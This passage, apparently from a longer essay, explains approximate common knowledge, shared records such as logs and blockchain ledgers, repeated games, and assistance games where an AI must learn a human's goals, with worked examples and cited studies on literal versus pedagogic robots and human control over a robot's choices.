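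In *Uncommon Knowledge*, Lederman describes where such expectations might come from. People have often been in situations where one combination of actions was clearly best for everyone, and they have seen others do their part. Diners who pass the soup, for example, don't let go of the bowl without warning. Roman can draw on that experience to expect Columba to press, just as people know how to turn a doorknob they have never seen before, without thinking about what she thinks he thinks. Common knowledge of the payoffs, the height of the mast and both players' rationality wouldn't give him this expectation, because that common knowledge is consistent with neither of them pressing.

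The philosopher Richmond Thomason objected in 2021 to Lederman's use of a commonsense notion of rationality. He thinks the explanation should instead start from the mental processes by which people deliberate and come to hold attitudes, individually and in common. This is a fair complaint about the e-mail game, because saying that the user expects the assistant to be a type that moves assumes most of what needed explaining. Lederman's appeal to experience partly answers it, but he admits that this is a sketch and that finding out which features of a new situation people respond to would take much empirical work. The sketch is also least helpful for a user who is new to an assistant and so has seen very little of what it does when a confirmation fails to arrive.

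## Approximate common knowledge and how a shared record supplies it

A user who writes "the format is ready" in a log can't be certain that the assistant has seen it. But in the data-format example, the user needs only a 2/3 chance that the assistant moves. Theorists have defined weaker forms of common knowledge that replace certainty with a high probability or let the parties learn things at different times. A *shared record* is a store of past messages or actions that all parties can read and that each knows the others can read. Such a record can often meet these weaker standards.

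### Common p-belief

A person *p-believes* a fact if they give it probability at least p. The fact is *common p-belief* if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on at every depth.

The economists Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, found a way to check the whole chain at once. Their test resembles Aumann's use of self-evident events. A fact is common p-belief if some event F has happened and:

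1. whenever F happens, everyone gives F probability at least p;
2. whenever F happens, everyone gives the fact probability at least p.

If there is no such event, the fact isn't common p-belief. An event that meets the first requirement is *p-evident*.

Lecture slides by Oyama (2015), *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*, contain a short proof. Whenever F happens, everyone p-believes the fact. Everyone also gives F probability at least p, so everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes the fact. This is the second level of the chain, and repeating the step gives every later level. For the converse, suppose the fact is common p-belief, and let F be the event that it is. Each level of the chain holds only in states where the previous level holds, so the probability a person gives to all the levels holding is the limit of the probabilities they give to the individual levels.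 When F happens, each of those is at least p, so the limit is too, and F passes the test.

The definition requires each person to p-believe that *everyone* p-believes the fact. A weaker chain goes through one person at a time, so that the user p-believes that the assistant p-believes that the user p-believes the fact, and so on. The two chains are equivalent for knowledge but not for probabilistic belief, because someone can assign probability 0.6 to each of two events and a much lower probability to both happening together. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris 1999) constructs a case in which an event almost always satisfies the weaker chain at p = 0.99 but is never common 0.51-belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the two chains as equivalent for every p, but Morris's examples show that they aren't.

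Common p-belief matters for games because it determines when a risky joint action can be an equilibrium. Suppose F is an event that happens only if the format is ready, and the user and the assistant each plan to move whenever their own information is consistent with F. Each should follow the plan if they then give F a probability of at least 2/3, so the plan is an equilibrium exactly when F is 2/3-evident. Common 2/3-belief that the format is ready therefore makes it reasonable for both to move. Even then, never moving is also an equilibrium, and a user who expects the assistant to stay will stay too.

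### One message or endless confirmations

The first example is the earlier e-mail game, still with a 10% loss rate but without confirmations, so the user's computer sends a single message if the format is ready.

Let F be the event that the format is ready and the message has arrived. When F happens, the assistant has the message and is certain of F. The user knows that the format is ready and believes with probability 0.9 that the message has arrived. F is therefore 0.9-evident, and both are certain that the format is ready, so its readiness is common 0.9-belief. Both can move because 0.9 is above 2/3.

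When the automatic confirmations again continue without limit, the players' possible situations can be listed in order: the user has no confirmation, the assistant has the first message but no reply, the user has one confirmation, and so on. As in the e-mail game's induction, a player in any of these situations assigns probability 0.526 to the other being one step earlier in the list and 0.474 to the other being one step later.

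Any event F that might pass the test has an earliest situation in this list. The player in that situation thinks the other is more likely than not one step further back, outside F, and so gives F a probability of at most 0.474. This holds for every such F, so the readiness of the format can't be common p-belief for any p above 0.474. With a loss rate of ε, the limit is (1 − ε)/(2 − ε), which is always below 1/2. If the network loses one message in a thousand, a single unconfirmed message gives common 0.999-belief, but endless confirmations give less than 0.5.

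The confirmations do harm because a missing confirmation is evidence that the message was lost, since a user who expects one gets it 81% of the time.

Morris shows the same effect without any messages. Somebody draws a number from 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the chance of a 0 is some small δ. If two people learn nothing about the draw, it is common (1 − δ)-belief that the number isn't 0. Suppose instead that one person learns which of the sets {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on contains the number, and the other learns which of {0, 1}, {2, 3} and so on contains it. Each person now usually *knows* that the number isn't 0. But with Morris's probabilities, in which each number is slightly less likely than the one before, it is never common p-belief that the number isn't 0, for any p of 1/2 or more.

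The user and the assistant could agree to ignore the confirmations, so that the user moves whenever the format is ready and the assistant moves whenever it has the first message. At the 10% loss rate, the user's expected payoff when the format is ready is then 1.4. A user who secretly waited for a confirmation before moving would get 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, only 0.22 more. At a loss rate of one in a thousand, the gain from waiting is about 0.002. The agreement is therefore close to an equilibrium before the exchange begins. But once a user has failed to get a confirmation, keeping to the agreement has an expected payoff of about −1.16 at the 10% loss rate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia reports, Monderer and Samet found that high common p-belief supports coordination in the e-mail game if one judges the plan in advance, but not if one judges it with the player's later information. If no replies are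 possible, the plan is an equilibrium by both standards.

A fixed limit on confirmations also makes approximate common knowledge possible. If the assistant's computer confirms the message and the exchange then stops, the format's readiness is common 0.9-belief when both messages arrive. This happens 81% of the time, compared with 90% for a single message.

### A log entry that both may read

Suppose a test run writes an entry in a log if the format is ready, and the user and the assistant have no other way of finding out. The assistant reads the entry with probability 0.99 and the user with probability 0.9, independently. Let F be the event that both have read it. An assistant that has read the entry gives F probability 0.9, and a user who has read it gives F probability 0.99. F is therefore 0.9-evident, so when both have read the entry, it is common 0.9-belief that the format is ready. If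 each expects the other to move after reading, moving is worth 1.4 to the assistant and 1.94 to the user.

The less reliable reader determines the level of approximate common knowledge, because the other party has to allow for that reader's lapses. If the user reads the log only 60% of the time, moving is worth 6 × 0.6 − 4 = −0.4 to the assistant, so it stays. A user who has read the entry is still 99% sure that the assistant has read it too, but can predict that it will stay, so the user stays as well. Both would still stay if the assistant read the log more reliably.

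It would help if the log added a read receipt, a mark that appears when the user opens the entry and that the assistant sees with probability 0.99. The user gets no confirmation that the assistant saw it. An assistant that sees the mark is certain that the user has read the entry, and the user assigns probability 0.99 to the assistant having seen the mark. The format's readiness is then common 0.99-belief whenever the assistant sees the mark, which happens about 59% of the time. They both move only in those cases, but without the mark they would never have moved.

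These calculations assume that the two read the log independently. If they read it only 60% of the time but always together, each would be certain, on reading it, that the other had read it too. Looking at the same screen during a call can therefore help two people coordinate better than a log that each checks fairly often on their own.

Extra readers make coordination harder if everyone has to move. With five readers who each read independently with probability 0.9, each assigns a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 0.656, to the other four all having read the entry. This is just below 2/3, so five readers fail to coordinate, while four would succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a similar finding by the philosopher Cédric Paternotte, who argues that common p-belief captures what people ordinarily mean by common knowledge, but that it becomes less robust as the group grows.

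### Conditions on a shared record

The log example takes for granted that both parties find the same entry and understand it the same way. A record has to meet four conditions to support this kind of reasoning:

1. Both parties read it.
2. Each knows that the other can read it, and expects the other to do so.
3. Nobody can change it without both parties finding out.
4. Both parties draw the same conclusions from it.

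Lewis's account of a basis for common knowledge, such as a public announcement, covers every condition here except the third. He didn't need that one because an announcement like the cook's at the barbecue is over in a moment, and nobody can alter it afterwards. But a user and an assistant may read a record at different times, so the user has to consider whether the entry has changed since the assistant read it.

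The user doesn't have to be certain of any condition, but doubts about several conditions compound. Suppose the user assigns probability 0.9 to the assistant having read the entry, 0.9 to the entry having stayed the same, and 0.8 to the assistant understanding "ready" as the user does. If these are independent, the probability that all three hold is only 0.648, which is too low for the user to move even though each condition is likely to hold.

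The game theorist Michael Chwe showed that whether people act together can depend on what they know about what others can see. In one of his examples, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, four people are each willing to join a revolt if at least three take part. Each person knows how willing their own contacts are, and everyone knows who is in contact with whom. Suppose the contacts form a square: 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 3 with 4, and 4 with 1. Everyone knows of three willing people, counting themselves, but nobody joins. Person 1 doesn't know whether person 3 is willing. If person 3 were unwilling, person 2 would stay home, because person 2 doesn't know whether person 4 is willing and so couldn't count on three people. Person 1 therefore can't count on person 2 to join.

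If person 1 is in contact with person 3 instead of person 4, there are still four links, but now 1, 2 and 3 are all in contact with one another. Their willingness is common knowledge among them, so all three can join. This common knowledge arises without an announcement, entirely because everyone knows who can see what. A log whose access list everyone knows creates common knowledge in the same way.

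**Co-presence.** In 1981, Clark and Catherine Marshall asked how people in conversation decide what they can treat as common knowledge, since nobody checks an endless chain of "I know that you know that I know". They proposed that people look for co-presence, a situation in which the speaker, the listener and the thing in question are all openly present together. Two people at a café table can treat their meeting as common knowledge because they are both sitting there. Clark and Marshall extended the idea to things mentioned earlier in the conversation and things everyone in a shared community knows.

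A session history, the shared record of one working session, mostly provides co-presence based on earlier mention. Clark and Marshall noted that this kind of co-presence also depends on assuming that the listener understood the words and can recall them. A written record helps with recall if both parties can still consult it, but it does little for understanding.

These rules of thumb don't produce strict common knowledge. Gonczarowski and Moses point out that the two people at the café may notice each other at slightly different moments, which is enough to prevent it. They still think Clark and Marshall's conclusion is right.

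### Knowledge that arrives late

One way to relax the timing is to allow a delay. A fact is common knowledge *within a delay* Δ if everyone will know it within Δ, everyone will know within Δ that everyone will know it within Δ, and so on. Halpern and Pass (2017) explain in *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of the Blockchain Protocol* that the members of a fixed group need exactly this to act within Δ of one another, just as they need strict common knowledge to act simultaneously.

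Whether a delay is acceptable depends on what happens in the meantime. The user and the assistant can convert their halves of the program ten minutes apart if incompatible halves cause trouble only when somebody runs it overnight, but ten minutes may be far too long if the program is handling payments.

*Eventual* common knowledge is weaker still. Everyone will at some point know the fact, everyone will at some point know that everyone will at some point know it, and so on, with no limit on how long this takes. This is enough when both parties only have to act eventually, but it doesn't help a user who has to judge whether the assistant will have acted by Friday.

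A reliable clock can restore strict common knowledge when message delays are limited. Halpern and Pass describe lawyers who require signatures by 11:30 for a contract that takes effect at noon. If it is common knowledge that the lawyers' messages arrive within five minutes, and everyone can see the same clock, then at noon it is common knowledge that the contract is in force.

Gonczarowski and Moses define a kind of common knowledge that requires neither a shared clock nor a fixed delay. The sender knows something *when sending* and the recipient knows it *when reading*. Their condition for this kind of common knowledge uses *co-occurrence*. Two events co-occur if, in every possible outcome, either both happen at some time or neither ever does. When delivery is certain, sending a message and receiving it co-occur.

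They apply this to a version of the generals' problem in which one general learns around noon whether conditions will be right for an attack at sundown. Each general needs at least an hour to prepare. An emissary carries the news to the other general in one to two hours, and neither general has an accurate clock. Strict common knowledge doesn't arise before sundown, when it is too late to prepare. But if the first general prepares when he sends the emissary, and the second when he receives him, they are in equilibrium and both attack. The definition isn't needed to see that this plan works, but it is useful because it covers a large family of such games, however the generals communicate. If the penalties for failure are infinite, an equilibrium with an attack exists exactly when there are two events, one for each general, such that it is common knowledge between them, as those events occur,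 that conditions will be right and that both events leave an hour to prepare.

If the penalties are finite, Gonczarowski and Moses replace common knowledge with common p-belief, relaxed in the same way. This version fits an ordinary log best. The other party may never read an entry, but when writing it, the writer can consider it highly probable that the other party will read it and learn of it then.

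### The blockchain ledger

Halpern and Pass mainly study blockchains, and their work is the closest formal study of a shared record. A blockchain, the system behind Bitcoin, is a ledger of transactions, and each participant keeps a copy. The copies can differ in length, and their latest entries may later disappear. Participants come and go, and some may break the rules. Halpern and Pass call a participant *honest* if it has followed the rules since joining.

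The analysis starts from a property called *T-consistency*. Once at least T entries follow an entry in an honest participant's copy of the record, that entry is in every honest participant's copy from then on. Such an entry is called settled on that copy.

T-consistency alone isn't enough for common knowledge. Suppose T is 6, the assistant's copy has 100 entries and the user's has 93, and entry 90 reads "format ready". Entry 90 is settled on the assistant's copy, so the assistant knows that the user's copy contains it. But only three entries follow it on the user's copy, so the user doesn't know whether the entry will remain or whether the assistant has it. The user will never find out if their copy never grows.

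The missing property is *Δ-weak growth*, which means that once one honest copy reaches a certain length, every honest copy will be at least that long within time Δ. The user's copy will then have at least 100 entries within Δ, and entry 90 will be settled there too. The assistant knows this in advance, and the user will be able to reason the same way about the assistant.

When both properties hold, a settled entry is common knowledge within a delay among honest participants. Within Δ, they will all know from then on that the entry is settled, within a further Δ they will all know from then on that they all know this, and so on. "From then on" also covers honest participants who join later. Halpern and Pass also proved that a ledger gives this kind of common knowledge only if an entry settled on one honest copy is settled on all of them after Δ.

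No blockchain known at the time guaranteed both properties. Bitcoin's has them with high probability if most participants are honest and its settings suit the delays in the network. Halpern and Pass therefore proved a second version of the theorem, which sets aside the unlikely cases in which the ledger fails. It limits the probability of those cases as assessed before the ledger starts running. If a participant later finds evidence that something has gone wrong, they can no longer rely on that low initial probability.

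They also asked whether this is enough for signing contracts. In their example, two people want to sign once some event is settled on the ledger, and a judge checks the timing against a third copy. Both gain if they sign within 2Δ of the event being settled on the judge's copy, and anyone who signs alone suffers an infinite loss. It is an equilibrium for each to sign as soon as the event is settled on their own copy, because no two copies are more than Δ apart. The ledger's properties must hold without exception because the loss is infinite, but if it were finite, they would only need to hold with high enough probability.

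Other arrangements require more. If the signatures themselves have to appear on the ledger, new entries must be added within a known time. If the deadline is measured in entries rather than hours, the ledger also must not grow so fast that other transactions crowd out the signatures.

A log kept in one place avoids much of this. There are no competing copies, so T can be zero, and Δ is the longest time either party takes to check it. But if old entries can vanish from one party's view, T-consistency fails and the argument doesn't apply. Halpern and Pass allow for participants who don't know whether they are honest, because a fault may have made them depart from the rules without noticing. An assistant that has lost part of a log with no sign of the loss would be in that position.

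### Public and private histories in repeated games

In a *repeated game*, the same players face the same choice many times, and each can respond to what happened before. The *public history* is the shared record of past moves or signals that every player has observed. Game theorists usually assume this record is perfect.

A public history makes equilibria much easier to find. If everyone's plan depends only on that history, each player can always work out what the others plan to do next without guessing what they privately saw, and knows that the others can do the same. After any public history, the rest of the game is also a repeated game of the same kind, so one can check whether the plans form an equilibrium by asking, at each public history, whether any player would gain by departing from their plan.

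Computer scientists use the same idea to design teams of programs that share one payoff. *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues, 2021) builds on a method by Ashutosh Nayyar and two co-authors, in which an imagined coordinator sees only the public observations. The coordinator gives each player a rule that specifies what to do for every piece of private information the player might have. Each player can run an identical copy of the coordinator, so no separate one is needed. The copies produce the same rules because they receive the same public record.

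Sokota and colleagues compared this approach with five other learning methods on six very small card games. Simple learning with the coordinator solved all six. Three of the other methods solved four games each, one solved three, and one solved a single game. The difficulty is the number of possible rules. If two players each have five actions, and one has two possible pieces of private information while the other has three, the coordinator has 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations to choose from at a single decision. The method also assumes that one designer builds every player. A user doesn't run a copy of the assistant's coordinator, so the user and the assistant have to arrive at compatible rules in some other way.

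Suppose a user and an assistant share a project. Each week, both decide whether to put in effort, and a test then passes or fails, partly by luck. One plan that can sustain effort is for both to work until the first failure and then stop for good. If the result is public, they stop at the same time. But if each gets a separate report of the result, and the reports occasionally differ, a user who sees a failure can't be sure that the assistant saw one. If it didn't, the assistant will keep working after the user has stopped.

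The economists George Mailath and Stephen Morris showed in 2002 that such unforgiving plans often stop being equilibria even when the players' signals almost always agree. Plans that depend only on the last few rounds remain equilibria if following them was strictly better than departing from them when signals were public, and if the players' signals are now close enough to public.

Short memory helps because the plan then depends on fewer reports that could differ. Suppose the two reports differ with probability 0.001 each week, whatever either party sees. If a plan depends only on the last three weeks' reports, each party can be 99.7% sure that the other has seen the same three, so the event that these reports match is 0.997-evident. If a plan depends on every report since the start, the chance of at least one difference after 1,000 weeks is about 63%. A difference also stops affecting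 the three-week plan after three weeks.

Private signals can make it impossible to compute whether players can coordinate. *Infinite games with finite knowledge gaps* (Berwanger and Mathew, 2014) studies endless games in which players try to achieve a common goal whatever nature does, but each sees only part of what happens. Earlier researchers had proved that no algorithm can determine, for every such game, whether the players have a joint plan that always succeeds, even when there are only two players. In the games used in these proofs, the players have to track what each knows about the other's knowledge, and so on, through a number of levels that grows without limit.

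One known exception occurs when the players' information is ordered, so that one player sees everything the next one sees. An assistant that could see all of its user's information would meet this condition, but the human and the AI in the alarm-clock game don't, because each sees something the other can't.

Berwanger and Mathew found another exception, for games in which the players keep regaining common knowledge of the current state, however the game goes. They proved that the gaps between these moments have a fixed maximum length, so the players never need more than a limited number of levels. An algorithm can then decide whether a successful joint plan exists and construct one if it does, although this may take an enormous amount of computation. Checking whether a game meets the condition is comparatively easy.

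This suggests that a record doesn't have to be complete. A user and an assistant could work separately for a while, as long as they regularly reach points where both can see the state of the project and each knows that the other can. But the theorem assumes that the players count rounds together and remember everything they have observed, so it doesn't directly apply to an assistant that loses part of its history.

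### Learning from a public history when payoffs are private

Most of these results take the payoffs as common knowledge, but a user and an assistant may know little about each other's payoffs. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, studied repeated games in which AI agents see all past actions, but each sees only its own payoffs. The payoffs are noisy, and the agents don't initially know the average payoff from each combination of actions.

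In Kang's procedure, an agent keeps a list of strategies the others might be following and a list of payoff tables it might itself be facing. After each round, it updates the probabilities on both lists, samples one item from each, and chooses the best plan for that pair. Kang proved that if all agents eventually respond nearly optimally to what they have learned, and their forecasts of each other become accurate, play almost surely comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game and stays there. The agents never need to learn each other's payoffs, because they can learn how the others behave from the public history.

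The theorem's conditions are demanding. To show that the procedure meets them, Kang assumes that the other player's true strategy and the agent's own true payoff table are both on the lists from the start, and that experience eventually rules out any wrong item that would lead to a different plan. The result also excludes some games of strong conflict, such as rock-paper-scissors, and doesn't establish how long learning takes.

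Kang tested the procedure with two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open-weight language model, in five games that included the prisoner's dilemma and a pricing game. Each run lasted at least 200 rounds, and Kang measured how often play in rounds 190 to 200 followed a particular cooperative equilibrium. Play followed it 99.5% to 100% of the time when the copies knew the payoffs, and 73% to 79% of the time when they had to learn their own payoffs. With unknown payoffs, the same model reached at most 10% when it simply chose an action, and at most 15% when it predicted the other player's next move and then responded.

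The prompt helped the agents with the hardest part of coordination by describing the cooperative strategy and telling each agent to expect the other to follow it. The experiment therefore tests whether agents can carry out a joint plan once each has reason to expect the other to follow it. The two copies also had the same list of strategies and descriptions. A person and an assistant would have to get both the expectation and the shared descriptions from somewhere else.

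## Assistance games, where the AI must learn what the human wants

Kang's agents had to learn their own payoffs, whereas a user usually knows what they want and the assistant has to find out. An *assistance game* models this situation by giving a human and an AI the same payoff, which only the human knows at the start. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the version that most later work builds on. They call the AI a robot, although it may be only software.

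### What the players have to know

The game consists of:

- a set of states S, the situations the world can be in;
- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot;
- transition probabilities T, which give the chance of each next state for every current state and pair of actions;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters θ, each describing something the human might want, and a reward function that gives both players the same reward, depending on the state, their actions and θ;
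- a prior P₀, which gives the probability of each combination of starting state and θ;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now.

Chance draws the starting state and θ from the prior, and only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions and then see what the other did.

The 2016 definition states only that both players know the prior. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) states the usual convention that the structure of the game is common knowledge. This covers everything on the list except the true value of θ. To predict what the robot will do, the human also has to know how it updates its probabilities when it sees the human act.

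In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The robot starts out treating all values of θ as equally likely. It watches the human make two items, then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. A human who thinks only about their own two items makes two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that expects this behavior concludes that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. But if the human makes one of each, the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Teaching the robot this way is worthwhile whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55).

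Now suppose the human is wrong about the prior and thinks the robot is already sure that θ is between 0.45 and 0.55. Such a robot would make 50 of each even after seeing two staples, because 90 staples would be worth at most 90 × 0.55 = 49.5. The human therefore sees no need to teach and makes two staples, and the actual robot makes 90 more. The human loses about 4 by misjudging what the robot believed at the start, even though both saw everything that happened.

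### Reducing two players to one planner

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid the regress of beliefs about beliefs by turning the game into a planning problem for a single decision-maker. That decision-maker is Nayyar and colleagues' imagined coordinator, which sees only public information.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses a cooking task as an example. The human wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes) and can't tell the robot which. At each step, each player adds one unit of an ingredient or does nothing. Both get a reward of 1 if they make the meal the human wants.

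1. The coordinator sees the ingredients and all past actions, but not which meal the human wants. It starts with the prior probability of each meal.
2. It gives the robot an action. It gives the human a rule that covers every possible θ, such as "add bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup".
3. The human applies the rule to the true θ, and everyone sees the resulting action.
4. The coordinator updates its probabilities. It knows the rule, so tomatoes tell it that the human wants soup. If the rule had been "add meat either way", it would have learned nothing.
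5. It uses the new probabilities to choose the next action and the next rule.

Only θ is hidden from the coordinator, so it faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard problem in which one agent plans without seeing everything. General algorithms exist for solving POMDPs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that for every pair of strategies in the original game, the coordinator has a plan with the same expected reward. They also showed that in some optimal pair of strategies, the players' choices depend on the past only through the current state and the robot's probabilities for θ.

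No real coordinator exists, so the players have to work out for themselves what it would choose. The robot can do this because it has the same information as the coordinator. The human can do it only by working out the robot's probabilities from the prior, the rules used so far and their shared history, which is possible because the robot has no private information. If the robot had seen something the human hadn't, or had started from a different prior, the human might follow a rule suited to beliefs the robot doesn't hold. If the robot assumed a different rule from the one the human was following, it would misread the human's action.

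If the human knows how the robot will respond, and the robot knows the human's rule, each can choose a best response without an infinite chain of knowledge about what the other knows. But few users know even that much about their assistant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that computing both strategies centrally assumes someone can program both players, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality". They also leave the problem of choosing between equally good pairs of strategies for later work.

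The reduction also takes a lot of computation. With four possible actions and two meals, the coordinator must consider 4² = 16 rules for the human at each step, and with six meals it must consider 4,096. Malik and colleagues removed this search. The human knows θ, so once a planner has fixed how the robot would respond to each action, it can calculate the human's best action directly. With two ingredients and three recipes, this cut the computing time from about 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds. The method can also handle humans who make mistakes, as long as the planner knows how likely each mistake is, but it still assumes that the human takes the robot's plan into account when choosing.

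The resulting strategies can be hard to guess. In one solution to the cooking task, the robot starts by adding meat. A human who wants soup then adds tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing. Adding bread would do more to prepare the sandwich, but both meals contain bread, so doing nothing is the clearer signal. The robot interprets inaction as a request for a sandwich, and the strategy works only if the human knows the robot will interpret it that way.

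### Robots that wrongly expect to be taught

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when the robot is wrong about whether the human is teaching. They distinguish two kinds of human and two kinds of robot:

- the *literal human* pursues the goal directly;
- the *literal robot* assumes that the human is literal;
- the *pedagogic human* chooses actions that teach the literal robot what the goal is;
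- the *pedagogic robot* assumes that the human is pedagogic.

In one example, a robot watches a human walk and has to infer whether walking on the grass is acceptable. The pavement is always acceptable. If the grass is too, a literal human is equally likely to use either, while a pedagogic human always walks on the grass to show the robot that it is allowed. If the grass is off limits, both keep to the pavement.

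Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that the grass is fine, then sees the human on the pavement. A literal robot lowers that probability to 1/3, because half of the literal humans who could use the grass take the pavement anyway. A pedagogic robot lowers it to 0. The pedagogic robot's conclusion is too strong if the human was literal, and the literal robot's is too weak if the human was pedagogic.

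To put numbers on these errors, suppose the robot must then decide whether to take a shortcut across the grass. The shortcut is worth 3 if the grass is fine and −1 if it isn't, and going around is worth 0. After seeing the human on the pavement, the literal robot still takes the shortcut, because 3 × 1/3 − 1 × 2/3 is above 0. The pedagogic robot goes around. The average payoffs are:

| | Pedagogic human | Literal human |
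| --- | --- | --- |
| **Pedagogic robot** | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| **Literal robot** | 1 | 1 |

Milli and Dragan proved that the four pairs come in the same order, apart from ties, in every game with a shared payoff. Two pedagogic players do best, followed by a pedagogic human with a literal robot, then two literal players, and finally a literal human with a pedagogic robot. The proof assumes that each robot is a best response to the kind of human it expects, and that with a literal robot, the pedagogic human does at least as well as the literal one. If U(human, robot) is the shared payoff, then:

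1. U(pedagogic, pedagogic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal), because the pedagogic robot is the best response to a pedagogic human;
2. U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal), because the pedagogic human improves on the literal one when the robot is literal;
3. U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic), because the literal robot is the best response to a literal human.

The mismatched pair with the pedagogic robot therefore never does better than the other mismatched pair. Milli and Dragan conclude that a literal interpretation may be the safer choice. The theorem alone doesn't establish this, because it doesn't account for how many people are pedagogic. In the grass example, if a share f of people are pedagogic, the pedagogic robot averages 0.75 + 0.75f, which is more than the literal robot's 1 when f is over one third.

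### Evidence from people and simulations

Milli and Dragan tested the four pairs on demonstrations that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 online participants. The participants moved around a grid to a goal worth 10 points, crossing tiles of three colors. Each color was either safe or lost them 2 points per step, so the robot had to distinguish eight possibilities. In one condition, which measured literal behavior, participants were paid only for their own points. In the other, the experimenters told participants that another person would see their route and then play on a different grid, and that this learner's points would count towards the participant's bonus. These participants more often visited several safe colors or looped over safe tiles.

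As the theorem predicts, a pedagogic robot watching literal people was significantly less accurate than a literal robot watching people who were trying to teach. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot when both watched people who were trying to teach. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but the theory predicts the opposite, and the pedagogic robot did do better with simulated humans who taught exactly as the model assumes.

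Milli and Dragan suggest that real teachers are somewhere between literal and pedagogic. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal one for only 70% of the participants asked to teach. In a simulated population with this mix, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's barely changed. They point out that this is only part of the explanation, because a pedagogic robot with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal one. People must also have departed from the model in ways nobody has identified.

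Giving the robot a more accurate model of people didn't help. One reason is that a model can predict behavior more accurately yet be less useful for inferring goals. Its predictions might get worse for actions that several goals could produce and improve only for actions that a single goal would produce. In the latter case, the robot would have inferred the goal anyway.

The experiment also lacked many of the conditions that an assistance game assumes. Participants thought a person would watch them, so they couldn't have known how either robot would interpret their route. The results are good evidence about robots that learn from people who don't know how the robots learn, but weaker evidence about robots whose users do know.

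Malik and colleagues simulated the same kind of mismatch in their cooking task, with three ingredients and four recipes. The table gives the share of runs in which the pair made the right meal, first with a robot that expects a perfectly rational teacher and then with one whose model of the human is correct.

| How the human behaves | Robot expects a rational teacher | Robot's model is correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
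| Teaches, no mistakes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Teaches, some mistakes | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Literal, no mistakes | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Literal, some mistakes | 0.36 | 0.48 |

The success rate falls from 1.0 to 0.74 if the human doesn't teach, and to 0.36 if the human also makes mistakes. Most of this loss seems to come from the human giving the robot less information, because correcting the robot's false assumption about the human raises 0.36 only to 0.48. If the human doesn't teach but makes no mistakes, the correction lowers the rate from 0.74 to 0.70, which is probably noise, since a robot that plans for exactly this human should do at least as well. The grass example is similar. With a pedagogic robot, the payoff falls from 1.5 to 0.75 if the human doesn't teach, and correcting the robot's assumption raises it only to 1.

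In a pilot study, Malik and colleagues had 12 people cook with two virtual robots, one that expected teaching and one that didn't. They told participants which was which, giving them some of the knowledge that the theory assumes. The robot that expected teaching did significantly better only in the hardest version, with five recipes, though 10 of the 12 participants preferred it. Many participants said they had behaved much the same with both robots, so telling them may have had little effect. Because the sample was tiny and ten participants had a technical background, the study is at most weak evidence that people teach naturally when the task is short.

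### Whether the human can correct the robot

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) offer a different defense of the robot that expects the human to teach it. They argue that such a robot gives the human more control.

In one example, a human and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, with the human going first. An L shape needs one block on top and one at the side, while the alternative shape needs both at the side. A literal human who wants the L is equally likely to start with either block.

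Suppose the robot initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the human wants the alternative. If the human puts a block at the side, a literal robot raises this to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18%. It still thinks the L is more likely, so it puts its own block on top. If the human starts with the top, the robot puts its block at the side. The result is an L either way, so the human cannot get the other shape. This happens whenever the robot's initial probability for the alternative is below 1/3, even if the robot assumes that the human is perfectly rational.

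A pedagogic robot reasons one step further. A human who wants the alternative should start at the side, because starting on top would rule it out. A human who wants the L has a slight reason to start on top, because this makes even a literal robot certain of the goal. If the human is rational enough to act on that slight reason, "side" always means the alternative and "top" always means the L, whatever the robot believed at first. Signaling this way doesn't reduce the reward, because an L needs one block in each place anyway. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that one round of such reasoning produces an optimal equilibrium in every assistance game where it gives each goal its own signal without reducing the reward.

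They keep the assumption that both players know the prior, which lets the human calculate the robot's beliefs. The human's incentive to start on top can also be extremely small if the literal robot in this reasoning rarely makes mistakes, so a person seems unlikely to discover the code this way. But a person who has been told the code has a strong incentive to use it, because the robot will then build the right shape.

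The benefit depends on the human knowing the code. If 90% of people want the L, the literal robot is right 90% of the time and never builds the alternative. The pedagogic robot is right every time with people who know the code, but with literal people it misreads half of those who want the L, so it is right only 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 55% of the time. Milli and Dragan's warning applies here too, and such a robot should come with an explanation of how it interprets its user.

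### When the AI sees things the human doesn't

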